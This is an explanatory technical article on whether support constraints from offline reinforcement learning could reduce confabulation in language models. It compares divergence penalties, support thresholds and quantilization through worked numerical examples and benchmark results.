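# Support constraints from offline reinforcement learning as a tool against confabulation

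## What are confabulation and offline reinforcement learning?

Confabulation, in a language model, is a fluent and specific assertion that the model lacks adequate knowledge to support. The usual example is a biography. A fine-tuned chat model asked about the life of a little-known person may well give a birthplace, a university, a first job and a prize, in the order and tone of the biographies it learned to imitate, with many of the details invented. Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024) start from this case in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*. They argue that when a question goes beyond what a model learned from its original training text, its output drifts toward the answers it was fine-tuned to give to other questions it lacked the knowledge to answer.

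Offline reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, has a problem that looks similar to confabulation. It trains a decision-making program on a fixed set of records, and the program can go badly wrong by choosing actions that the records don't cover. Researchers have worked on keeping such programs close to their data since about 2018. Whether their methods could also reduce confabulation depends on how alike the two problems are.

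### What confabulation is and is not

The word "confabulation" comes from medicine, where it means the false accounts that some patients with brain damage give to fill gaps in memory, without meaning to deceive. According to *Confabulation* (2024), one reason to prefer it to "hallucination" is that it does not suggest that a language model has sense experience. Many papers still use the two words interchangeably.

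Confabulation differs from lying because a liar knows the truth and says something else. Something comparable could happen in a model if training rewarded a false answer while the weights encoded the right one. In the example of the invented biography, the weights don't encode the correct facts, so the answer is a confabulation.

Confabulation also differs from repeating a falsehood learned in training. If a large share of the training text states that people use only a tenth of their brains, a model may repeat it every time anyone asks, so the answer is wrong but not arbitrary. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) defines a confabulation as a claim that is both wrong and arbitrary, meaning that it changes with irrelevant details such as the random seed. In one of its examples, a model asked for the target of the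 cancer drug sotorasib sometimes names the right protein variant and sometimes a neighboring one, under identical instructions. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) describes a widely used chatbot that gave three different titles for one researcher's doctoral dissertation, all wrong, and then three wrong birthdays.

Failure to recall a known fact is harder to separate out, because it looks the same as not knowing the fact. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They counted a fact as stored if the model could supply it when given the original passage, cut off just before the fact. They counted it as known only if the model could also answer differently worded questions about it, in both directions (which club hosted the band's first gig, and which band played its first gig at the club). GPT-5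 and Gemini 3 had stored 95 to 98% of the facts, yet the frontier models failed to recall 25 to 33% of them unless they first produced intermediate reasoning. So a good part of what looks like missing knowledge is stored but not recalled. However, the study covers facts that were likely to be in the pretraining data, so it gives little reason to expect that models have stored facts about a person with no Wikipedia page.

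Researchers have no agreed test for these distinctions. In *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026) reserve "confabulation" for a confident error that persists through every rewording of the question and every change of sampling settings they try. If any variant produces the right answer, they call the error a "semantic illusion". This nearly reverses how Farquhar and colleagues classify errors. The sotorasib error is a confabulation under Farquhar and colleagues' definition, but Kim and colleagues would call it a semantic illusion because the right answer sometimes appears. A misconception that the model repeats under every phrasing counts as a confabulation only under Kim and colleagues' test. Comparing rates of "confabulation" across papers therefore requires checking which test each paper used.

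Both tests also count only wrong answers. A definition based on missing knowledge is stricter because it also counts answers that are right by luck. For example, a model that doesn't know someone's birthday and guesses still has about one chance in 365 of being right.

### How a language model gets its answers

Training starts with pretraining, in which the model learns from an enormous amount of text to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) from the tokens before it. The resulting base model continues text and does little else. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) prompts the base version of Llama 3.1 405B with "The president of the united states in 2006 was". It continues with George W. Bush, then the governor of Florida, a senator from Arizona and a string of stray web text. Tülu 3 405B, a model with further training, answers the same prompt with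 Bush's name and the dates of his two terms, then stops.

Models acquire nearly all their factual knowledge during pretraining, where nothing marks sentences as true or false, and OpenAI's explanation of factual errors starts from this fact. Larger models make fewer mistakes in spelling and matching brackets because these follow regular patterns, but a person's birthday doesn't. A model that has read the date once or never can't work it out from other dates, yet it has learned very well from many biographies where a birthday belongs in the text.

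Supervised fine-tuning comes next. People or other models write answers to a set of prompts, and the model learns to imitate them. It still predicts the next token, as in pretraining, but the text now consists only of questions and good answers. The model picks up the habit of answering at this stage. The training signal measures agreement with the written answer, not whether the base model had learned the facts in that answer.

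The third stage is reinforcement learning from human feedback. The model produces two answers, y₁ and y₂, to a prompt x, and a person picks the better one. From many such choices the developers train a reward model, a second network that gives any answer a numerical score r(x, y). The usual formula ties scores to choices as follows:

P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = exp r(x, y₁) / (exp r(x, y₁) + exp r(x, y₂))

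If one answer scores one point higher than another, people should prefer it about 73% of the time, and if it scores two points higher, about 88%. The language model then generates new answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the language model's weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. Developers now often add another stage for mathematics and code, where a program can check the result. A program can seldom check claims about an obscure person's life, so the score for those answers has to come from a model of what people like.

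### Learning from a fixed set of records

*Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Levine, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) uses the treatment of patients as an example of reinforcement learning. The state s is the patient's condition, as shown by symptoms and test results. The action a is a further test or a treatment. Each action leads to a reward r, which might be high if the patient recovers, and a new state s′. A policy, written π(a|s), gives the probability of each action in each state. The aim is to find the policy with the highest expected return, which is the sum of all later rewards, each multiplied by a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 once for every step of delay.

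In ordinary, online reinforcement learning, a program tries actions and adjusts to the results. No hospital would let a half-trained program experiment on patients this way. Offline reinforcement learning instead starts from existing records, each containing a state, an action, a reward and the next state. The policy that chose the actions in those records, here the doctors' policy, is called the behavior policy. The program gets no further data and doesn't act until training is over.

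The program could imitate the doctors, but offline reinforcement learning aims to do better. *A Survey on Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Prudencio, Maximo and Colombini, 2022) explains that it does this partly by joining good stretches of different records into a course of treatment that no single patient received. To improve on the records, the program has to judge choices that the doctors made rarely or never.

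Most methods make that judgment with a value estimate, Q(s, a): the return to expect from taking action a in state s and following the policy afterwards. For a policy that always takes the action with the highest estimate, and for transitions without chance, the true values obey the Bellman equation:

Q(s, a) = r + γ · max Q(s′, a′)

The value of an action is the immediate reward plus the discounted value of the best next action, with the maximum taken over all actions a′ available in the next state. The learning algorithm repeatedly goes through the records and moves the left side of the equation toward the right side. The right side is itself an estimate, and it depends on value estimates for every available next action, including those that no record contains.

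### Extrapolation error, step by step

That last detail causes the problem that Fujimoto, Meger and Precup (2018) named extrapolation error in *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration*. The program assigns unrealistic values to combinations of state and action that it has not seen.

Suppose a robot stands at a door. It can stop there, which earns 5 and ends the run, or go on to a ledge, which earns 0. At the ledge it can take a ramp, which earns 4, or jump, which breaks the robot and earns −10. Either choice ends the run. The discount factor is 0.9. The records contain many runs in which the robot stopped at the door and many in which it took the ramp, but none in which it jumped. The program must still estimate a value for the jump, and its estimate happens to be 8.

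| Choice | In the records? | True value | Learned value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ledge: ramp | yes | 4 | 4 |
| Ledge: jump | no | −10 | 8 |
| Door: stop | yes | 5 | 5 |
| Door: go on | yes | 0.9 × 4 = 3.6 | 0.9 × 8 = 7.2 |

No record corrects the 8. The maximum at the ledge picks it over the correct 4, and the Bellman update carries the error back to the door, where going on now seems worth 7.2, more than stopping. The records cover going on at the door thoroughly, but its value in the last row is still wrong. If there were a corridor before the door, the error would spread back another step, giving 0.9 × 7.2 = 6.48 instead of 4.5. When the robot acts, it walks to the ledge and jumps, for a return of 0.9 × (−10) = −9, which is worse than every run in the records.

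If the arbitrary number had been −3, it would have had no effect, because it would not have been the maximum. Estimates are equally likely to start too high or too low, but taking the maximum favors those that are too high. This bias grows with the number of unseen actions. If ten unseen actions are truly worth 0 and their estimates have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 1, the highest estimate is about 1.5 on average.

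An online learner would jump once, receive −10 and lower its estimate. An offline learner cannot try the jump, and more records of the same kind would not correct its estimate. Fujimoto and colleagues proved that, for a finite table of states and actions, learning from fixed records finds the best policy for an altered world in which each unseen action ends the run and gives a reward equal to the program's initial estimate. In the example, the program has correctly solved a world in which jumping gives a reward of 8.

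In practice, a neural network replaces the table and estimates the value of an unseen action from what it learned about similar ones. *For SALE* (2023) calls such a value "effectively a guess". *Regularized Behavior Value Estimation* (2021) describes another problem that networks introduce. Because their outputs vary smoothly, raising the value of a recorded action can also raise the value of a nearby unseen one, which feeds back into the next round of targets.

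The effect is large in experiments, all of them on simulated robot control. Fujimoto and colleagues trained two programs with the same algorithm on the same stream of records from a hopping robot. The first controlled the robot as it learned, while the second never acted and did much worse in every trial. When they trained a program only on a million steps recorded from an expert, it soon chose actions the expert would not have taken, and its value estimates grew without limit. Levine and colleagues reproduce a result on another simulated robot in which performance rises and then collapses as training continues, and a larger dataset does not generally prevent the collapse. One family of remedies keeps the learned policy near the behavior policy, either by limiting which actions it may use or by penalizing it for moving away. Other methods deliberately keep the value estimates low or reduce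 the uncertain ones.

### How far the comparison goes

Text generation can be described in the same terms. In *From r to Q*, Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024) define the state as the prompt plus the text so far and the action as the next token, which is added to the old state to form the new one. The policy is the language model itself. *Offline RL for Natural Language Generation with Implicit Language Q Learning* (2022) applies offline reinforcement learning itself, training a model on a static dataset with tokens as actions. One can also treat a whole claim or a whole answer as a single action. For questions of fact, the claim is the natural choice, since a single token is rarely true or false.

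On this reading, an unsupported claim corresponds to an action outside the data. Pretraining gave the model no basis for writing "born in Leeds" rather than "born in Hull" in this person's biography, just as the robot's records gave no basis for assigning the jump any particular value.

But the problem in offline reinforcement learning is a wrong value estimate, whereas confabulation is a wrong, or at least groundless, statement. An unseen action is not bad in itself, and the jump might have been worth 20. A confabulated statement is faulty as soon as the model makes it, whether or not anything has estimated its value. Supervised fine-tuning involves no value estimate or maximization, yet models trained only this way still confabulate. Their problem is closer to that of an imitator in a situation where it can copy the original's manner but lacks the knowledge behind it.

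Reinforcement learning from a reward model is much closer to the robot's situation. The human judgments are usually a fixed set, and a network fitted to them scores each new answer. This is true even though the language model keeps producing new answers during training, as in online learning. Suppose that people mostly preferred detailed biographies to thin ones, in comparisons where the details were correct. The reward model may then give 2 to a detailed but invented biography and 1 to a short answer that admits how little is known. Training favors the invented biography, and no new human judgment corrects its score. This is extrapolation error in nearly its original sense, since the reward model scores answers without data to support the scores, and optimization favors answers whose scores are too high.

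The Bellman step mostly does not apply here. In the standard arrangement that Lambert describes, one prompt and one answer make up the whole episode and a single reward covers the answer, so there is no earlier state for the error to spread to. Rafailov and colleagues point out that the step does not vanish entirely, because common algorithms still fit a value for every token. Unlike the robot's error, which spread backward from the ledge to the door, a false claim in text spreads forward into later sentences. Once "born in Leeds" is on the page, it is part of the state, and a school in Leeds becomes a likely continuation.

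The word "outside" is also less clear for text than for the robot, whose records either contain a jump or do not. A language model gives every token in its vocabulary a nonzero probability, so zero probability cannot identify unsupported claims. Absence from the training text cannot identify them either, because a true sentence that nobody has written may follow from facts the model has learned.

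## How does a support constraint differ from a divergence penalty?

A divergence penalty and a support constraint both keep a learned policy near the behavior policy. The penalty grows as the learned policy's action frequencies move away from the behavior policy's, while the constraint lets those frequencies change and rules out only actions that the behavior policy takes too rarely. The choice matters most when an action is rare in the data and its estimated value is much too high, which is the situation that extrapolation error produces. The experiments below compare such methods on simulated robots, mazes and video games, and they all measure reward or task success rather than factual accuracy.

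### The two rules as formulas

Take a single state. Write β(a) for the behavior policy's probability of action a, π(a) for the learned policy's, and Q(a) for the estimated value. The penalty method chooses π to maximize

Σ π(a) Q(a) − λ · KL(π, β), where KL(π, β) = Σ π(a) log(π(a) / β(a))

The first sum is the return that the estimates predict, and λ sets the price of moving away from β. At the best π, shifting a little probability from one action to another can't bring a gain, so Q(a) − λ log(π(a) / β(a)) must have the same value for every action. Solving for π(a) gives

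π(a) = β(a) · exp(Q(a) / λ) / Z

where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Each action keeps its behavior probability, multiplied by a factor that grows exponentially with its estimate. With a very large λ the learned policy copies the behavior policy, and as λ approaches 0 it always takes the action with the highest estimate. The same penalty appears in reinforcement learning from human feedback, which Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, treats as "KL-regularized control".

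The support constraint maximizes the same first sum under a different condition:

maximize Σ π(a) Q(a), with π(a) = 0 wherever β(a) ≤ ε

The solution is to take the action with the highest estimate among those whose behavior probability exceeds the threshold ε. Above the threshold, behavior probability has no further effect, so an action that the behavior policy takes 2% of the time is treated the same as one it takes 90% of the time. In sequential problems, the restriction also applies to the Bellman equation, where the maximum is taken only over next actions above the threshold. At the ledge, this leaves the robot only the ramp. Going on from the door is then worth 3.6, so the robot stops at the door, which is worth 5.

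The order of the two policies in the KL divergence matters. KL(π, β) averages over the actions that the learned policy π takes. It is infinite if π ever takes an action that the behavior policy β gives zero probability, but dropping recorded actions raises it relatively little. KL(β, π) averages over the actions in the data. It is infinite if π drops any action that β takes, however bad that action is, and it can stay small while π spends much of its time outside the data. If a program copies the doctors half the time and otherwise gives a treatment that no doctor ever gave, KL(β, π) is only log 2, or about 0.69, while KL(π, β) is infinite.

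Mao, Qu and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Neighborhood-Constrained Q Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, call KL(π, β) the reverse KL and KL(β, π) the forward KL, where π is the learned policy and β is the behavior policy. Minimizing the forward KL amounts to imitating the data. One simple method, TD3+BC, adds an imitation term to the policy's objective (*Revisiting the Minimalist Approach to Offline Reinforcement Learning*, 2023). Mao and colleagues prove that limiting either divergence caps how far the learned policy's return can exceed the behavior policy's. If the behavior policy is poor, a policy under a tight limit therefore can't do much better, even if the data contain the best action.

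Because KL(π, β) is infinite outside the exact support, a divergence penalty excludes every action with zero behavior probability, whatever the value of λ. The two rules differ over rare actions, which matter in practice because a fitted model of the behavior policy usually gives almost every action some probability. Always taking an action with behavior probability 0.001 adds log 1000, about 6.9, to the divergence, and always taking one a thousand times rarer adds only 13.8. Since the penalty grows only logarithmically as actions become rarer, a large enough error in the value estimate can outweigh it. A support constraint that sets a threshold on behavior probability excludes every action below that threshold, however large the error.

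### A worked example with three actions

These numbers are invented for illustration. Action A is common and worthless, B is less common and good, and C is very rare and harmful but has a high estimated value.

| Action | Behavior probability | True value | Estimated value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 0.899 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 0.100 | 1 | 1 |
| C | 0.001 | −1 | 5 |

The formulas give these policies and returns:

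| Rule | A | B | C | Estimated return | True return |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Copy the behavior policy | 89.9% | 10.0% | 0.1% | 0.11 | 0.10 |
| Penalty, λ = 2 | 83.5% | 15.3% | 1.1% | 0.21 | 0.14 |
| Penalty, λ = 1 | 68.1% | 20.6% | 11.2% | 0.77 | 0.09 |
| Penalty, λ = 0.5 | 3.8% | 3.1% | 93.1% | 4.69 | −0.90 |
| Threshold 0.2 | 100% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Threshold 0.01 | 0 | 100% | 0 | 1 | 1 |
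| Threshold 0.0005 | 0 | 0 | 100% | 5 | −1 |

No value of λ makes the penalty work well here. The best true return is 0.15, at a λ of about 1.5. Making B as likely as A requires a λ that multiplies B's weight by about 9 relative to A's. Since C's estimate is five times B's, the same λ multiplies C's weight by 9⁵, or about 59,000, which more than offsets C's rarity. If C's estimate were correct, a small λ would bring the return close to 1.

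The estimated return also rises as λ falls, even while the true return collapses, so someone choosing λ from the estimates alone would pick the worst setting in the table.

Any threshold from 0.001 to just under 0.1 works perfectly here. A higher one excludes the good action, and a lower one admits the harmful one. A support constraint relies on estimates being worse for rare actions, and the example favors it by making the overrated action the rarest. If the best action had probability 0.001 and the overrated one 0.1, every threshold low enough to admit the best action would also admit the overrated one. That case is less likely, because an action that makes up a tenth of the records usually has enough data to correct its estimate.

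### From BCQ to BRAC

Fujimoto and colleagues proposed an early remedy for extrapolation error, batch-constrained Q-learning (BCQ). They proved that in a deterministic environment, one can evaluate a policy without extrapolation error for every reward function only if the policy keeps to recorded transitions. A policy learned under that restriction does at least as well as the behavior policy from any recorded state. But a robot's action is usually a list of continuous numbers, so requiring an exact match with the records would be far too strict. BCQ therefore trains a generative model of the behavior policy, samples several candidate actions from it, uses a second network to adjust each one slightly, and takes the candidate with the highest estimated value.

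The number of candidates acts as a soft threshold. In the three-action example, leaving out the small adjustments, 30 draws include B about 96% of the time and C about 3% of the time, and choosing the candidate with the highest estimate gives an average true return of about 0.90. With 1,000 draws, C appears 63% of the time and the average return is negative. *Benchmarking Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2019) adapted BCQ to discrete actions, and this version outperformed all the earlier algorithms in the comparison on Atari games with data from a single policy.

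Kumar, Tucker and colleagues (2019), in *Stabilizing Off-Policy Q-Learning via Bootstrapping Error Reduction*, objected that BCQ in effect holds the learned policy to the proportions in the data. If the behavior policy acts almost at random, a policy close to it does too, even when the data would be enough to learn something much better. They argued for restricting only the support. Their bound on the distance from the optimal return has two parts. One grows as the permitted policies move away from the data and rely on worse estimates, and the other is the return lost because the best policy may not be permitted. Raising the threshold ε reduces the error from bad estimates but increases the loss from excluding good actions.

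Their algorithm, BEAR, only approximates this rule. It uses maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) to compare a few actions from the data with a few from the learned policy, which requires samples but no probabilities. Kumar and colleagues found in simulations that with few samples, MMD depends mostly on whether two distributions cover the same range and much less on how likely each makes the values within it. On simulated robots with data from a half-trained policy, BEAR beat BCQ by a wide margin, while BCQ often did about as well as plain imitation. When they replaced MMD with a KL divergence, results stayed good in some cases, such as on expert data, but got worse on data from the half-trained policy, even after they tuned the KL version by hand.

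Later the same year, Wu, Tucker and Nachum (2019) disputed that last result in *Behavior Regularized Offline Reinforcement Learning*. They built a framework, BRAC, that let them swap one component at a time. BRAC subtracts a divergence from the policy's objective and, in one version, also from the value targets, so that the value estimates include penalties for diverging at later steps. They compared MMD, two ways of computing the KL divergence, and the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far probability has to move to turn one distribution into the other. They tested on four simulated robots with five datasets each, and searched over six learning rates and five penalty strengths for every variant.

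None of the divergences did consistently better than the others. Two further measures, designed specifically to match support, brought no clear benefit in a brief trial. Wu, Tucker and Nachum concluded that "perhaps the most important differentiator" was whether each method had suitable settings. For example, KL looked worse than MMD when they ran it with the settings that suited MMD. When they ran BEAR with its recommended threshold, the weight on the constraint kept rising throughout training. This implied that the policy almost never satisfied the constraint, so in practice BEAR was working as a strong divergence penalty.

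These findings weaken the experimental case for BEAR but not the argument behind it. Wu, Tucker and Nachum suggested that noise in their datasets mostly led the robots into different states and did little to vary the actions within any one state. Constraining support would then be nearly the same as constraining proportions. They thought the distinction might matter in problems with fewer states, or in contextual bandits, where each situation calls for a single decision. Training a language model with one reward per answer is a contextual bandit problem, though they ran no such test.

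Their tuning also relied on trying policies in the real environment, which a true offline learner can't do. The learned values predicted poorly which settings worked best. The three-action example has the same problem, since the lowest threshold gives the highest estimated return.

### Pessimistic values and density thresholds

*Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2020) changes the value estimates themselves. Its method, CQL, adds a training term that lowers the estimates for actions the current policy favors and raises them for actions in the data. Under mild conditions, the learned value of a policy is then no higher than its true value. This is the usual form of pessimism, and it requires no explicit rule about which actions the policy may take.

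CQL nevertheless acts as a divergence penalty. For a finite table of states and actions, one round of CQL subtracts α · (π(a)/β(a) − 1) from the ordinary update, where α is the strength of the pessimism. Suppose the example's current policy is the one from the λ = 1 row, and α is 0.1. That policy gives C 112 times its probability under the behavior policy, so C's estimate drops from 5 to about −6, while B's drops only from 1 to 0.9. *Reducing Conservativeness Oriented Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021) identifies the resulting gap in the policy's value as the Pearson chi-squared divergence, Σ (π(a) − β(a))² / β(a).

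The chi-squared divergence penalizes rare actions much more than KL does. Always taking C gives a divergence of 999 instead of 6.9, and always taking B gives 9 instead of 2.3. With a weight of 0.05 on the chi-squared divergence, the best policy in the example takes B 95% of the time and C 5% of the time, for a true return of 0.90. The highest true return with a KL penalty is 0.15. The choice of divergence can therefore matter a lot for a single decision with a badly overrated rare action, even though it made no consistent difference on BRAC's simulated robots.

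Wu, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Supported Policy Optimization for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, went back to the threshold on behavior probability. Their method, SPOT, fits a model of how likely each action is under the behavior policy and starts from the condition that every chosen action must exceed ε. Enforcing that in every state is impractical, so they average the logarithm of the probability over states and turn the condition into a penalty. The policy then maximizes

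Q(a) + λ log β(a)

SPOT's training loss is the KL penalty without the term that rewards the policy for spreading its choices. In the three-action example, the policy selects C when λ is below about 0.74 and A when λ is above that. It never selects B, because any λ large enough to put B ahead of C also puts A ahead of B. The loss therefore still penalizes actions according to how rare they are, even though it was derived from a threshold.

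Wu, Wu and colleagues measured how improbable each method's actions were under the behavior policy and compared the methods on benchmarks at the same level of strictness. SPOT matched or beat the others across the range of strictness, while BEAR constrained its policy only loosely and performed poorly. These experiments, like those on BRAC, relied on access to the real environment to choose the penalty strength.

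### Data that vary from state to state

The best argument for support constraints is that a penalty has the same weight in every state. Singh, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Offline RL with Realistic Datasets*, give the example of a program that learns from driving records. Nearly every driver stops at a red light, so the program should copy them closely. When merging onto a highway, some drivers merge quickly and safely, but many hesitate or cut in dangerously, so the program should copy only the minority who merge well. A penalty strong enough to make the program stop at red lights also makes it copy the bad merging, while one weak enough to allow good merging also lets it experiment at red lights.

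Singh and colleagues showed this with a maze where the recorded behavior always heads for the goal in narrow corridors but mostly heads the wrong way in wide rooms. CQL and another method that keeps close to the data's proportions did not reach the goal at any penalty strength tested. With a strong penalty the policies wandered in the rooms, and with a weak one they hit the corridor walls. Singh and colleagues also proved that when the required distance from the data varies greatly between states, even the best single weight may allow little safe improvement over the behavior policy.

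The paper's own method, ReDS, modifies CQL. It trains an extra model to find actions that are common in the data but have low estimated value, then lowers the value estimates for both those actions and the current policy's actions. Ordinary CQL raises the estimates for everything in the data, including common mistakes. ReDS cancels much of that increase for the mistakes, so the policy can move away from them in the wide rooms while still being pushed to stay within the data in the corridors. ReDS reached the goal in 80% of attempts.

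The larger tests used a simulated four-legged robot in medium and large mazes. In the "noisy" datasets, the randomness of the behavior varied by region, and in the "biased" ones, the behavior favored particular routes in particular regions. IQL, the third method in the table, learns its values only from recorded actions, so it never has to estimate the value of an unseen one.

| Dataset | ReDS | CQL | IQL | BEAR |
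| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Medium maze, noisy | 73 | 55 | 44 | 0 |
| Medium maze, biased | 74 | 73 | 48 | 0 |
| Large maze, noisy | 53 | 42 | 39 | 0 |
| Large maze, biased | 45 | 50 | 41 | 0 |

The advantage appears on the noisy datasets, which by Singh and colleagues' measure vary about twice as much between states as the biased ones and nine times as much as the standard maze data. Simulated robot-arm tasks show the same pattern. On a hard sorting task with highly variable data, ReDS succeeded in 23% of attempts and CQL in 6%, while on an easier task with more uniform data both succeeded in 31%. This would also explain why the BRAC experiments showed no benefit from matching support, since the standard benchmarks vary little between states.

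BEAR was also designed to constrain support, but it scored 0 on all four maze datasets, as did a second earlier method that the paper puts in the same category. The results are therefore better evidence for ReDS than for support constraints in general. In the mazes, each method also ran with the settings that suited it on the standard datasets. Wu, Tucker and Nachum had shown that reusing settings this way can distort a comparison, and some of CQL's deficit on the noisy data may come from a penalty strength chosen for more uniform data. The smaller maze is better evidence on this point, because the other methods failed there even after tuning.

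### Support-only and neighborhood constraints

Two methods from 2025 are designed to come closer to the pure rule. Gao, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Policy Constraint by Only Support Constraint for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, point out that BRAC and SPOT both still favor the more common actions inside the support. Their method, OSC, removes that preference by giving the same fixed bonus λ to every action above the threshold and no bonus to the rest. In the three-action example with a threshold of 0.01, OSC chooses B for any bonus above 4. Within the support, OSC chooses the action with the highest estimate, but because the bonus is finite, a large enough overestimate outside the support could still outweigh it.

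With a sharp step, a small error in the estimated behavior probability can push an action across the boundary and change its score by the full bonus. Gao and colleagues therefore replace the step with a steep curve and estimate probabilities with a diffusion model, a type of generative model that fits complicated distributions well. Their loss did poorly in many environments when they used the simpler model from SPOT. Performance also depended on the threshold, because a loose one admitted actions with unreliable values and a strict one left out good actions, as in the three-action example.

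ANQ, a method from Mao and colleagues, avoids modeling the behavior policy. It lets the learned policy consider any action within a certain distance of a recorded one, and the distance is larger around poor recorded actions, where there is more to gain from searching. Mao and colleagues prove that with enough samples, these neighborhoods approximate the true support. They also limit how much the estimated value can differ between a recorded action and its neighbor. This keeps the estimate from growing without limit, but it doesn't make the estimate correct unless the true value also changes gradually. That is often a reasonable assumption for small changes in the force on a robot's joint. It is less reasonable for factual text, where two statements about a person's birthplace can differ by one word even though only one is true.

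The table below shows total scores on D4RL, a standard collection of offline datasets. A score of 100 on a single dataset is roughly expert level. The locomotion column covers nine datasets from walking and running robots, and the maze column covers six.

| Method | How it stays near the data | Locomotion | Mazes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| TD3+BC | imitation term | 677 | 120 |
| CQL | pessimistic values | 699 | 218 |
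| IQL | recorded actions only | 692 | 392 |
| BEAR | approximate support matching | 309 | 142 |
| SPOT | penalty on low behavior probability | 773 | 360 |
| OSC | fixed bonus inside the support | 818 | 374 |
| ANQ | neighborhoods of recorded actions | 808 | 442 |

The figures come from the papers on SPOT, OSC and ANQ, which took many of the older methods' scores from earlier work. BEAR's maze score is from an older version of the datasets. Mao and colleagues report a locomotion total of 1,194.5 over 15 datasets, compared with 1,139.9 for SPOT. The 808 here is the sum of their scores on the nine datasets the other papers used.

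Newer support-based methods lead on locomotion, but the lowest score also belongs to a support-based method, and the 500-point gap between BEAR and OSC is far larger than the gap between SPOT and CQL. In the mazes, IQL beats both SPOT and OSC without estimating support. How well a method carries out its constraint seems to matter at least as much as which constraint it uses, which is close to what BRAC found in 2019. The benchmark results are therefore weaker evidence for support constraints than the experiments in which Singh and colleagues varied the data directly.

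### Quantilization

Quantilization limits how many times more likely than before an action may become. Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) proposed it outside offline reinforcement learning, as a safer alternative to maximizing a goal that leaves out some of what people care about. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) gives the example of a program told to win money on the stock market, with no regard for whether it causes a crash. A quantilizer ranks actions by estimated value, takes the top fraction q of the base distribution, and picks from that fraction at random, in the base proportions. This is the same as maximizing estimated value under the condition

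π(a) ≤ β(a) / q

With q at 0.1, no action can become more than ten times as likely as it is under the base policy. The expected amount of any harm is therefore at most ten times the base policy's, even if nobody has thought to measure that harm.

In the three-action example, the top tenth of the behavior policy consists of all of C, with probability 0.001, and almost all of B. The quantilizer takes C 1% of the time and B 99% of the time, for a true return of 0.98. The policy with a KL penalty at λ = 2 takes C about as often but returns only 0.14. Quantilization does better because it uses only the ranking of the estimates. Raising C's estimate from 5 to 5,000 would not change the quantilizer's policy, but it would make the KL-penalized policy almost certain to take C. BCQ's candidate draws impose a similar limit, since taking the best of 30 draws can make an action at most 30 times as likely,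 before the small adjustments.

Like a support constraint, quantilization ignores how large an estimate is, and like a divergence penalty, it admits rare actions in small amounts. It also depends on the total probability of a group of actions, while a threshold applies to each action separately. If C is replaced by 100 different harmful actions, each with probability 0.001 and an estimate of 5, and A's share is reduced to make room, a threshold of 0.01 still excludes them all and selects B. But together they fill the top tenth, so the quantilizer selects only harmful actions and returns −1. If instead B is replaced by 100 equally good variants, each with probability 0.001, and C is a single action as before, the quantilizer still returns 0.98. The threshold of 0.01 now excludes every variant of B and leaves only A, and lowering it enough to admit them also admits C.

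## What counts as support for a language model's claim?

A support constraint requires a behavior policy. For a language model, at least four things could serve as that policy, and the constraint works differently with each. The table applies them to the groundless claim that some little-known person was "born in Leeds".

| Source of support | Is "born in Leeds" inside it? | What the constraint becomes |
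| --- | --- | --- |
| Base model's token probabilities | Yes, it is a likely continuation | A rule about which tokens the model may generate |
| Fine-tuning answers | Yes, they include many birthplaces | Imitation of those answers |
| Reward model's training data | Yes, if people compared similar biographies | A limit on the answers that reinforcement learning may explore |
| Base model's parametric knowledge | No | A rule about which claims the training answers may contain |

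### Four candidates

The base model's token probabilities are the easiest measure of support to use, because they already form a policy and none has to be fitted to data. A constraint based on them keeps the output close to what people write. A claim that someone was born in Leeds passes because biographies usually give a birthplace and Leeds is a large city.

The fine-tuning answers most resemble the records in offline reinforcement learning, since each pairs a situation (the prompt) with an action that somebody chose (the answer). But staying close to them means imitating them, which doesn't prevent confabulation. A model that invents a biography in the way Kang and colleagues describe is still closely imitating its fine-tuning data.

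*Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (Dai, Chen and colleagues, 2025) defines the behavior policy as the next-token distribution of the reward model's training data. A support constraint based on this policy guards against bad reward estimates rather than groundless claims.

Only a definition of support based on parametric knowledge excludes the invented birthplace. In *Stick to What You Know*, Becker, Kemmler and colleagues (2026) break each fine-tuning answer into single claims and set aside those that the prompt already supplies. They call the answer knowledge-aligned if the base model's parametric knowledge covers every remaining claim. The claims include some that the answer never states. Writing a haiku, for instance, requires knowing that the form has three lines and a fixed pattern of syllables.

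This is a looser use of "support", because parametric knowledge is a set of claims and not a probability distribution over actions. In offline reinforcement learning, the records are fixed and the algorithm constrains the policy, whereas Becker and colleagues edit the records and then train the model to imitate them in the ordinary way. The resulting model can still make unsupported claims, but the idea is that it will not have been trained to do so.

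### Why exact support excludes nothing

A language model computes a score z for every token in its vocabulary and turns the scores into probabilities with the softmax function:

P(token i) = exp(zᵢ) / Σ exp(zⱼ)

The exponential of any finite number is positive, so every token gets some probability. So does every text, because its probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities. A token that scores 30 points below the best one still has about a ten-trillionth of the best one's probability. A rule that excludes only actions with zero behavior probability would exclude nothing, so a useful rule needs a threshold above zero.

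Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *The Invisible Leash?*, reach the same conclusion in a study of reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. They count a question as within a model's reach if the model's probability of answering it correctly exceeds a threshold ε. They can't calculate that probability directly, so they sample many answers and check whether at least one is correct. Taking more samples lets them detect rarer successes. If each attempt has a 0.1% chance of being right, the question has a 23% chance of counting as within reach after 256 samples and 98% after 4,096.

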